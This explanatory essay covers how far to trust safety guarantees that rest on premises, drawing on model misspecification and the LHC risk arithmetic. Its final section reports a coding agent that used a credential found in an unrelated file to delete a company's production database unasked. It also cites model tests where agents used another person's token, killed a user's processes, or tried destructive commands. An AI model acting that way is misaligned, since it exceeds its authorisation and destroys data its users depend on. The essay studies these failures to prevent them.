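# How an AI should act on guarantees that hold only if its own beliefs are correct

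## What a guarantee conditional on beliefs is

A conditional guarantee is a claim that an action or system is safe if stated premises about the world are true. Safety claims that rest on mathematics generally take this form, because a proof is about a model, and the model may differ from what it represents. An artificial agent that plans its own actions relies on a world model, a representation of how the world behaves and responds to the agent's actions. If the agent works out that an action is safe, that result depends on the world model being right, so the agent or its builders must decide how far to trust the conclusion.

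Navigation software stores roads as a network with a travel time on each link, and a mathematician can prove that a shortest-path algorithm always finds the quickest route through that network. The proof guarantees the quickest route on the actual roads only if the network matches them. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road, as closed and directed drivers onto a single-lane road (deCourville, *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*, 2026). Two-way traffic soon overwhelmed it, and some drivers had to reverse out. A provably correct algorithm could have chosen the same road if given the same false closure.

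### Carrying a proof from the model to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give exact definitions for the two halves of such a claim. Their subject is cyber-physical systems: machines such as drones and cars in which software controls physical parts. An abstract guarantee is a property that someone has established for a model. An operational guarantee is a claim about the real system in its real surroundings, one that observation could show to be false. A premise (engineers say "assumption") carries the abstract guarantee over to the operational one:

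(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letters have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | In route planning |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model | the stored road network |
| x | material prepared beforehand, such as training data or calibration logs | the records behind the travel times |
| w | the real system | the car and its navigation device |
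| e | the conditions it meets in operation | the roads and traffic that day |
| u | all four together: (w, e, m, x) | the whole situation, map and roads included |
| Ĝ | the abstract guarantee | no route through the network is quicker |
| A | the premise | the network and its times match the roads |
| G | the operational guarantee | no route on the ground is quicker |

If the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the whole situation satisfies the premise, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

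Li and colleagues require that a premise be true in at least one situation and false in at least one other. "The environment behaves reasonably" fails this test because nobody could tell what would count as a breach. "No distribution shift" passes. It means that the observations a machine makes in use follow the same probability distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate it. Statistical tests can detect a breach, after which error rates calculated from the old data are no longer reliable.

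### Three ways of being wrong

The mildest error is a wrong number in a model of the right form. *You Probably Shouldn't Use Google Maps for Hiking* (Crowe, 2026) relays the story of hikers who had to be rescued after Google Maps estimated their trip at 5 hours and 13 minutes. The hike can take 8 to 14 hours, but the estimate was based on a city walking pace. If only the pace is wrong, a few timed walks will correct it.

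An agent may also hold several models, one of them true, without knowing which. Economists call this ambiguity. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) illustrates it with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion, so there are 61 possible mixtures. The example also shows that being unsure of a number differs little from being unsure which model is true, since each possible number of black balls can count as a separate model. In both cases, the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers.

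Misspecification is the state in which the truth lies outside the set altogether. To see why it is worse, it helps to follow an agent as it learns. Suppose a delivery agent plans trips over a certain road and considers two hypotheses. On a good road one trip in ten is late; on a poor road, one in two. These two make up its hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which it gives any probability at all. Its prior, the probabilities it starts with, is 90% for "good" and 10% for "poor". Then a trip is late. Bayes' law gives the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence:

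P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "poor" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "good". The denominator is their sum, 0.14, so the posterior for "poor" is 0.05 / 0.14, or about 36%. After five late trips in a row, it rises to 99.7%.

If the road is poor, the agent has learned well. But suppose a bridge on it has collapsed, so every trip that way will be late. After five late trips, the agent is almost certain that the road is poor and forecasts an even chance that the next trip will be punctual. Its forecast is the same after five hundred late trips, because Bayes' law only redistributes belief among the hypotheses in the class, and "poor" fits better than "good". If the class had also contained "impassable", with a prior of just one in a thousand, ten late trips would have raised the probability of that hypothesis to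 about 91%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the term "realizability" for the condition that the true world has some prior probability. Without realizability, Bayesian learning keeps one useful property. If forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, no hypothesis in the class can ever beat the agent's total score by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior. For "poor" the amount is log 10, however many trips follow. This helps little here, because the best hypothesis available gives a 50% chance of success to a trip that cannot succeed. The posterior may also oscillate forever, stated probabilities may stop matching actual frequencies, and estimates of hidden quantities and of causes may be bad.

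An agent has a general reason to expect its hypotheses to leave out the truth: it is part of the world it is modelling. An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. Theorists have avoided related difficulties in idealised settings. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of environments in which a Bayesian agent's hypotheses contain the truth, even when other agents of equal power are present. The construction needs a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs like the agent will output.

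Even if every practical model is misspecified, some errors matter more than others. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) quotes the statistician George Box: "the scientist must be alert to what is importantly wrong". A road map that leaves out potholes is wrong but good enough for most journeys. An error matters for a conditional guarantee if it affects the step that leads to safety. The agent cannot tell whether it does by looking at its own posterior, which in the example put nearly all its probability on a falsehood. For this or a similar reason, Formenti treats misspecification partly as an attitude. A decision maker who faces only ambiguity accepts that enough information would single out one member of her set, while one who worries about misspecification uses the same set without committing to that view.

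### What engineers write down

Li and colleagues read 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 to find out which premises engineers rely on. Forty-three were on verification (proving that a design meets its specification), 36 on control, and 25 on runtime assurance (checks and recovery during operation). They extracted 321 guarantees and the 423 premises behind them, along with any statement of what happens if a premise fails. They sorted the premises under 14 tags, allowing several tags per premise, and coded a sample of 10 to 20% twice to check consistency.

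Modelling premises accounted for 53.8% of the tags. Examples are that a mathematical simplification is acceptable or that the model tracks the real machine closely enough. Conditions outside the system made up 19.0%, physical conditions 18.7%, and sensing and perception together only 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27%, yet premises about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety than of the support for performance. This is odd, because a car is unlikely to avoid a pedestrian it has not detected. Premises specific to neural networks were also rare, even where the system contained one. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started in one of a declared set of states, a condition that a reader could easily overlook.

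Some of this scarcity comes from the survey's design. Li and colleagues left out research on how people and machines interact, so they were bound to find few premises about human behaviour. They also warn that they may have counted some premises about sensing under their broad tag for abstraction, and that page limits may have kept some premises out of the papers. The percentages describe only published papers, and engineers of deployed systems may know more than these papers contain.

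Their advice on reporting is specific. Authors should state whether a guarantee depends on the starting state and, if it does, describe the set of permitted starts. They should give limits for sensor noise, delay and missing readings, and the lowest detection rate the proof can tolerate. For a neural network they should report figures such as its calibration error and the limits of its operating domain. In each case a short sensitivity analysis should show how the result changes as the premise loosens. For random events, Li and colleagues recommend a statement with two levels:

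Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over Ω, the chance events of a single run, and the outer one is over D, the collection of the data. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the claim is that at least 95% of possible data collections would yield a system that keeps its guarantee on at least 99% of runs. Saying only "99% safe" would leave out the chance that the engineers had drawn an unlucky data set.

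A well-stated premise can be short. In one of the surveyed papers, Yang and Ozay prove that a system that sometimes loses sensor readings is safe if at most k of any m consecutive readings are missing. A simple counter can check this premise while the system runs.

### When a premise is false

In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) writes the general form of a conditional guarantee as A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P, where ⊢ means that the property P can be derived from the premises. If a premise is false, the derivation is still valid, but it no longer gives a reason to believe that the actual system has property P.

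Premises can also contradict one another. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that a system is safe, so a safety proof from contradictory premises can be valid yet apply to no possible system. Gopinath gives the example of a guarantee that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, combined with an interface rule that lets the agent remove every means of revocation. Such a conflict may go unnoticed when different people write the two rules.

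A false premise also does not show that harm will follow. In their prose, Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee, but in their formula it is only part of a sufficient condition. Given Ĝ, G follows if A is true. If A is false, the argument no longer establishes G, but G may still hold. For example, a map that shows a road in Cornwall wrongly is inaccurate, but its route across Scotland may still be the quickest.

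The damage a false premise does depends on the action based on it. When the A9 was wrongly marked as closed on the map, the error caused days of congestion, and speeding drivers endangered residents along the narrow road. The opposite error, marking a road as open where none exists, can kill the driver. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reports on a lawsuit over the death of Philip Paxson, who drowned in North Carolina in 2022. The suit alleges that Google Maps directed him across a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier.

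### Questions for each case

To decide how far to discount a conditional guarantee, an agent must estimate the probability that a premise is false and the probability of harm if it is. The Large Hadron Collider risk estimates supply a formula that combines these probabilities. The agent's estimates of both come from beliefs that may themselves be misspecified, so it cannot simply use the model it doubts to calculate the discount.

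The agent must also decide what to report. A person told only "safe" cannot tell which fact to check. Gopinath recommends attaching to each consequential claim its premises, the evidence for them, their scope and duration, and the actions permitted while the evidence remains adequate.

A system can also monitor a premise, or check it during operation, as some verified vehicles do. Gopinath wants a monitor to classify each premise as established, violated or unknown, and to treat it as unknown when the evidence is missing or stale. The absence of an alarm proves little unless the monitor would have caught the failure. Even a sound check covers only the moment it is made, and the premise may fail before the action is over. It may be impossible to check premises about human motives directly.

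Finally, the agent needs a planned response to a failed check, because evidence changes nothing if no response is tied to it. In the Paxson case, according to the lawsuit, a local resident reported the missing bridge in September 2020 and Google acknowledged the report that November, but took no further action. The response also needs its own justification. Gopinath points out that a fallback, the simpler behaviour a system switches to, cannot rest on the premise whose failure triggered it. For example, a navigation device with a faulty map gains nothing by computing a second route from the same map. Stopping or waiting for a person's approval is not safe in every situation either.

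## The Large Hadron Collider risk estimates and the chance that an argument is wrong

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator, 27 km around, at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a microscopic black hole that swallows the planet, a "strangelet" (a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself), or a spreading bubble of lower-energy vacuum. Physicists argued that none of these posed a danger. Their conclusion was a conditional guarantee, because it held only if their physics, models and arithmetic were right.

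### Why physicists expected no harm

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than an LHC collision releases. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's official review by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), compares the number of these impacts with the number of collisions planned at the LHC. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life, while more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

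This comparison has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass through the Earth, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed the gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* by assuming at each stage that the previous reassurance had failed. Microscopic black holes should decay almost at once, because anything that colliding particles can form can also break up into such particles. If they did not decay, many would carry electric charge, which would slow even the fast ones until they stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived.

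That left black holes that were somehow both stable and neutral. Their growth would depend on the distance over which extra dimensions of space strengthen gravity. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 nanometres), a black hole could not grow significantly within the life of the solar system. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

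The legal scholar Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* how earlier reassurances had not lasted. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC could make one under certain assumptions. A 2003 CERN report then relied on the argument that any black holes would decay rapidly, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind that argument expressed doubts.

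### The formula

Three researchers at Oxford, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider reports as a test case for a general point. (The *Journal of Risk Research* published the final version in 2010.) An expert who calculates a risk gives the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the statement that the argument is sound, and ¬A the statement that it is not. Then:

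P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A)

Suppose an expert puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. About 99% of it comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation would achieve little. Even if the expert had proved the catastrophe impossible, making P(X | A) zero, the total would still be one in ten million. If an agent has proved its action safe, all the remaining risk likewise comes from the chance that the proof or one of its premises is wrong.

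The correction hardly affects ordinary risks. With the same two doubts, a stated risk of 10% becomes 9.99%. The correction is also rarely worth making when little is at stake. Ord and colleagues remark that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a tolerable loss. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among the roughly 6.5 billion people then alive, the second term must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and wanted more analysis before CERN relied on the safety report. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, but both sides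 considered that by far the most likely outcome.

### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts: the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). The chance that all three hold is P(A) = P(T) · P(M | T) · P(C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as a road map can be without showing potholes.

| Part | In predicting an asteroid impact | A historical failure |
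|---|---|---|
| Theory | the law of gravity | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it |
| Model | which bodies to include, and their positions, speeds and masses | The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8, because its designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7 |
| Calculation | working out the chance of a collision | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric |

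Ord and colleagues first used retractions to estimate how often arguments fail. Researchers who studied a large database of biomedical papers found about 6 retractions per 100,000 and estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. For calculation errors, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies implying that staff get 1 to 2% of doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

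None of these figures measures the chance of a serious flaw in a collider safety report, which is the число used in the formula. Biomedicine differs from particle physics, most of the statistical errors were in rounding or transcription, and a collider safety report gets more checking than most papers. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that the chance is anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. One analysis of an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York, used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

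The record of collider safety itself is more telling. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a selection effect. People can only observe a planet that has survived long enough for them to exist, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare. Old white dwarfs are better evidence, since people could exist to notice if they were missing. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to derive a new limit on how often such catastrophes occur, and Ord and colleagues treated the gap in the safety argument as closed.

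Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the repair contains a "fundamental error". He reasons that if catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving a given period is the same regardless of when it formed, so the rate can't be inferred from its formation date. If Kent is right, experts overlooked one flaw in a safety argument and introduced another while correcting it.

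### The chance of harm if the argument fails

The hardest number to find is P(X | ¬A), which was one in ten thousand in the worked example. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand, which raises the total to about one in a million, but they concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to choose for the LHC.

A lottery shows how a bad estimate for the case where a calculation is wrong can lead to a bad decision. In *The Prediction Hierarchy*, the pseudonymous blogger RobinZ (2010) imagines a one-dollar ticket with a one in 40 million chance of winning a million dollars. A buyer who is only 99.99% sure of those odds might treat the other 0.01% as a chance of winning, worth $100, and buy the ticket. This wrongly assumes that the ticket wins whenever the calculation is wrong. For that case, RobinZ instead uses the chance of winning one would expect knowing only that it is a lottery,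 which makes the ticket a bad purchase again.

Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) makes this a general rule that people should move back towards their prior if an argument turns out to be flawed. An argument trusted to 99% can therefore lower a probability by a factor of at most a hundred, even if it concludes that the event is almost impossible, because the 1% chance of a flaw still contributes 1% of the prior. The rule is harder to apply to the LHC because people disagree about the prior. RobinZ suggests comparing the collider with nuclear energy. Someone who compared it with earlier accelerators might start with a much lower prior, and the final figure would fall in proportion.

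Returning to the prior is not always right either. Commenting on RobinZ's post, Ord wrote that it depends on how the calculation could have gone wrong. If the only doubtful part is a minor correction, an error there leaves most of the result intact. Other arguments may also survive. When theorists showed in 2001 that the LHC might make black holes, the 1999 reassurance no longer held, but physicists still had good reason to expect the black holes to decay rapidly. Some flaws are also evidence of danger. If the designers of Castle Bravo had discovered their omission before the test, they should have expected a larger explosion. An agent should return to its earlier estimate only if the failed argument was its sole reason for leaving it, nothing in the argument survives, and the flaw is not evidence of harm or safety.

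Some critics feared that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. Physicists had at least described a mechanism by which the LHC might cause a disaster.

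### Doubting the discount

The estimate of a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is also a belief, and the agent that holds it may have made the flawed argument itself. Hume described this difficulty in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wanted to check each judgement against a record of the reasoner's past mistakes. But each check is another judgement that needs its own check, and Hume concluded that if we relied on reason alone, repeating the checks would leave us with no beliefs.

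A common reconstruction of his argument multiplies the probabilities. If each check is 90% reliable, 44 checks in a row leave 0.9⁴⁴, which is less than 1%. This leaves out the cases in which a check fails but the belief is true anyway. Including them, as the second term of the formula does, stops the collapse. Suppose the agent allows a 10% chance that its record of errors is misleading and that the true rate of flaws is one in a hundred:

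P(¬A) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019

The risk in the worked example almost doubles, to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. Doubts about the 10% would change it again, but as long as the agent considers only these two rates, their average cannot exceed one in a hundred. If the true rate is one in ten, the agent's beliefs about its own errors are misspecified, like those of the delivery agent that had never considered a collapsed bridge, and more averaging won't correct them. Robust control plans for the worst case in a set of possibilities instead of averaging over them, but someone still has to choose the set.

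Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, denies that reason requires the agent to keep adding doubts. Another blogger, komponisto, argues in *Advancing Certainty* (2010) that a belief in one's own fallibility needs evidence like any other belief. Once scientists understand why Kelvin went wrong, his failure is a weaker reason to distrust their current calculations. This is a fair objection to discounts based on vague unease, but removing known mistakes gives little protection against new kinds of mistakes.

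It also takes many cases to show that an error rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that its arguments fail less than once in a thousand times, an agent would need about 3,000 comparable arguments without a failure. To support a figure of one in ten thousand for the chance that a failed argument leads to harm, it would need about 30,000 failed arguments, none of which had led to harm. Someone other than the agent should record the results, because an agent that misses a flaw will count the argument as a success.

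The method can change a risk estimate substantially even if it is probably wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take stated risks at face value. In their example, the remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Independent arguments and later uses

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger, and that analysts test their methods on smaller, more frequent accidents. They also recommend finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the worked example, the second term would drop from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰.

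It is hard to ensure that two arguments are independent. If a single mistake with a probability of one in 10,000 would invalidate both, they fail together at least a hundred times as often as that calculation suggests. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, warns of this in the RHIC case, because physicists need theory to infer anything from cosmic rays, so an error in the theory could undermine the observational argument too.

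Dependence between arguments can also help. Giddings and Mangano explain that a black hole would lose its charge through quantum processes much like those that make it decay, so whatever prevented decay would probably also keep it charged. Charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If the decay argument failed, the argument from charge would therefore be stronger.

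Johnson applies the method to courts. He borrows error rates of one in ten and one in a hundred to show that the chance of a flawed assessment outweighs any upper limit placed on the LHC's risk. Since judges cannot settle the physics, he suggests that they look at how many judgement calls the argument contains and at the experts' interests. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's review worked in its theory division.

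In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied similar arithmetic to the structured arguments that developers use to justify releasing an AI system. They examined part of an argument that a system could not meaningfully help cyberattackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in all seven together, they needed 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that developers can be that confident about uncertain future events, though several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

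In Ord's formula, the 95% is P(A), and the probability of harm in the other 5% of cases is still unknown. Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models instead of human experts to estimate confidence in individual components. Outsiders can repeat the procedure, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

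## The coding agent that deleted a production database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and use online services as well as write code. This one was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion would have been harmless if it had affected only test data, but nobody had checked whether it would affect anything else.

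### The deletion and the recovery

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands to an online service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway a single volumeDelete command, which Railway's system ran without requiring confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

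The volume held the production database that customers were using. Its backups disappeared too, and the latest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data, after a two-day wait according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Most of that time was spent reaching the right person. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. A Railway employee told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*,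 that a support engineer had thought someone was already working on the request.

Crane and Railway disagree on two points. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups were permanently lost because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway kept other copies at another site, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

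### The premises nobody checked

Deleting the volume would have been safe only if nothing outside the staging environment used it. Something did, and checking what used the volume might have shown that.

Even if the agent's premise had been true, nobody had asked it to delete anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test resource, from overeager behaviour, such as using a credential the agent found. The PocketOS agent appears to have done both. Checking the volume could have prevented the loss, but only Crane could say whether he wanted the volume deleted.

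Crane had also relied on assumptions he hadn't checked. He stored the token because he believed it could only be used to change domains, and he counted on backups that, as far as he could tell afterwards, had been deleted along with the data.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model generates text that plausibly follows the text before it, which by then included the outcome and a demand for an explanation. It could have written the same words whether or not it had made that guess before the deletion. The agent also admitted breaking a rule against destructive git commands, although git is a version control system and a database volume is not part of it. A log of what the agent looked up before the deletion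 would be better evidence. Similarly, Anthropic hides an agent's own explanations from the model that reviews the agent's actions because they may be "persuasive rationalizations".

### Acting, checking or asking

Suppose the agent believes with probability p that the volume is used only for testing. A wrong deletion costs L hours of work, and a reliable check costs c hours. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while checking first costs c and avoids the loss. Checking is therefore better when

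(1 − p)L > c

If p = 0.99, L = 1,000 hours and c = 0.1 hours (six minutes), the expected loss from acting at once is 10 hours, a hundred times as long as the check takes. The agent should skip the check only if p is above 1 − c/L, which is 99.99% here. It would need a very long track record to justify a figure that high, and its p should be discounted anyway, like the physicists' stated risks. If only 90% of the premises it rates at 99% are true, the expected loss from acting at once rises to 100 hours.

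The agent can also leave the volume alone. If deleting it would save an hour's work, the expected gain is less than an hour and the expected loss is 10 hours, so doing nothing is better than deleting it without checking.

Real checks sometimes miss a false premise. If a check catches one with probability d, the expected loss from checking first becomes c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Asking a person is also a check, but c is larger because someone has to stop work and answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how well people catch dangerous commands. The experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command in a session with each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

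| Option | Expected cost, in hours |
|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 |
| Check reliably first (0.1 hours) | 0.1 |
| Use a check that catches 90% of false premises (0.1 hours) | 1.1 |
| Ask a person who catches 13.6% (0.5 hours) | 9.1 |

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a founder would probably take more care if asked about his own database. The form of the question may also matter, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to run a single command. An agent that asks "Does anything in production use this volume?" gives the person something specific to check.

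### Backups that fail together

The cost of a wrong deletion depends on whether anyone can undo it. Let r be the probability that a usable copy survives, R the hours needed to restore it, and D the hours needed to rebuild the data without it:

L = rR + (1 − r)D

With R = 10, D = 1,000 and r = 0.99, L is about 20 hours, and acting at once loses 0.2 hours on average. A six-minute check is then barely worthwhile. If no copy survives, L is 1,000 hours, and the check saves on average a hundred times as long as it takes.

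The right value of r is the chance that a copy survives this deletion. Two backups that each have an independent 1% chance of being lost will both be lost one time in 10,000. But if both are stored in the volume the agent deletes, they are lost every time. They have a common cause of failure, like two safety arguments that depend on the same mistaken theory.

With a delay before permanent deletion, r is the chance that someone notices in time. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route. The delay would probably have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes.

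Even a reversible deletion can do harm before anyone knows it is reversible. Railway's copies at another site made the loss much smaller than Crane feared. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and his customers had to do emergency work in the meantime.

### What the agent should report

Before an action like this, an agent should state each premise, the evidence for it, what it has not checked, and what follows if the premise is false. For PocketOS, a report using Gopinath's three statuses (established, violated and unknown) might have looked like this:

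| Premise | Evidence | Status | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staging uses the volume | The credential problem arose in staging | Unknown: the agent has not looked up what uses the volume | Rental firms lose their live bookings |
| The volume's backups will survive | Railway's documentation says that wiping a volume deletes them | Violated | The latest copy may be months old |
| Crane wants the volume deleted | He asked only for a routine task | Unknown: the agent has not asked him | The agent destroys something he wanted to keep |

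Because one premise was violated and two were unknown, the agent should have stopped and asked. Stopping was safe here because nothing had to be done to the volume immediately, although a vehicle in traffic may not be able to stop safely.

"Unknown" needs to be a separate status because a check that did not run can look like one that passed. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate meant to block faulty software releases. A data store had not started properly, so neither of the gate's two checks for false alarms ran, and only six of its eight checks for consistency did. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none, and reported a pass. This went on for about two weeks.

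Jeon repaired the gate by adding a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate also began comparing the number of checks it had run with the number it should have run. It failed on its next run and passed again only after engineers fixed the missing checks.

A coding agent could make the same error with a volume. If it searches for production services that use the volume and finds none, that is good evidence only if the search covered production. With a token that can read only staging, the search would find none even if production services did use the volume. The agent should report which environments it searched and which it could not access. Even a complete set of checks may be poor. Jeon's repaired gate still did not test whether its detectors worked well, and one of them triggered by a margin of less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

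### Whether agents check

Developers already ask for some of this caution in their published rules. According to Crane, Cursor's best-practice advice emphasises human approval for privileged operations. The default rules for auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, treat everything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. They block the agent from searching for spare credentials, or from cancelling a job just because its name resembles the one the user mentioned. These rules concern the user's consent more than how sure the agent must be of its facts.

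Anthropic had seen behaviour like the PocketOS agent's before it released the model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, describes a case in which the model lacked access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and used a token it had identified as another person's. In another case, the model thought a process it had started was broken and shut down all the current user's processes on that system.

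Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 in more than a hundred coding scenarios and scored, among other things, whether it checked assumptions and adjusted its confidence before acting. It did better than its predecessor and was more consistently cautious in scenarios that included wiping data volumes. Telling it to check with the user when uncertain made it noticeably safer. But when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks in a graphical interface, it often used unapproved workarounds, even when its instructions discouraged them. The coding scores came from another Anthropic model, which might share some of Opus 4.6's blind spots.

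The PocketOS deletion came after these tests, and newer models have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, October 2026) tested three agents in a situation much like the one at PocketOS. The setup included an expired credential, a token with broad powers, and a command that would destroy data. There were 30 runs in total, and in half of them the agents had a file of written rules. A program called a gate stood between the agents and a simulated service, and blocked forbidden requests before they took effect. In one run, an agent using a DeepSeek model had the rules but still tried the destructive command with an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate blocked it. One attempt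 in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%, so the test cannot show whether the rules helped.

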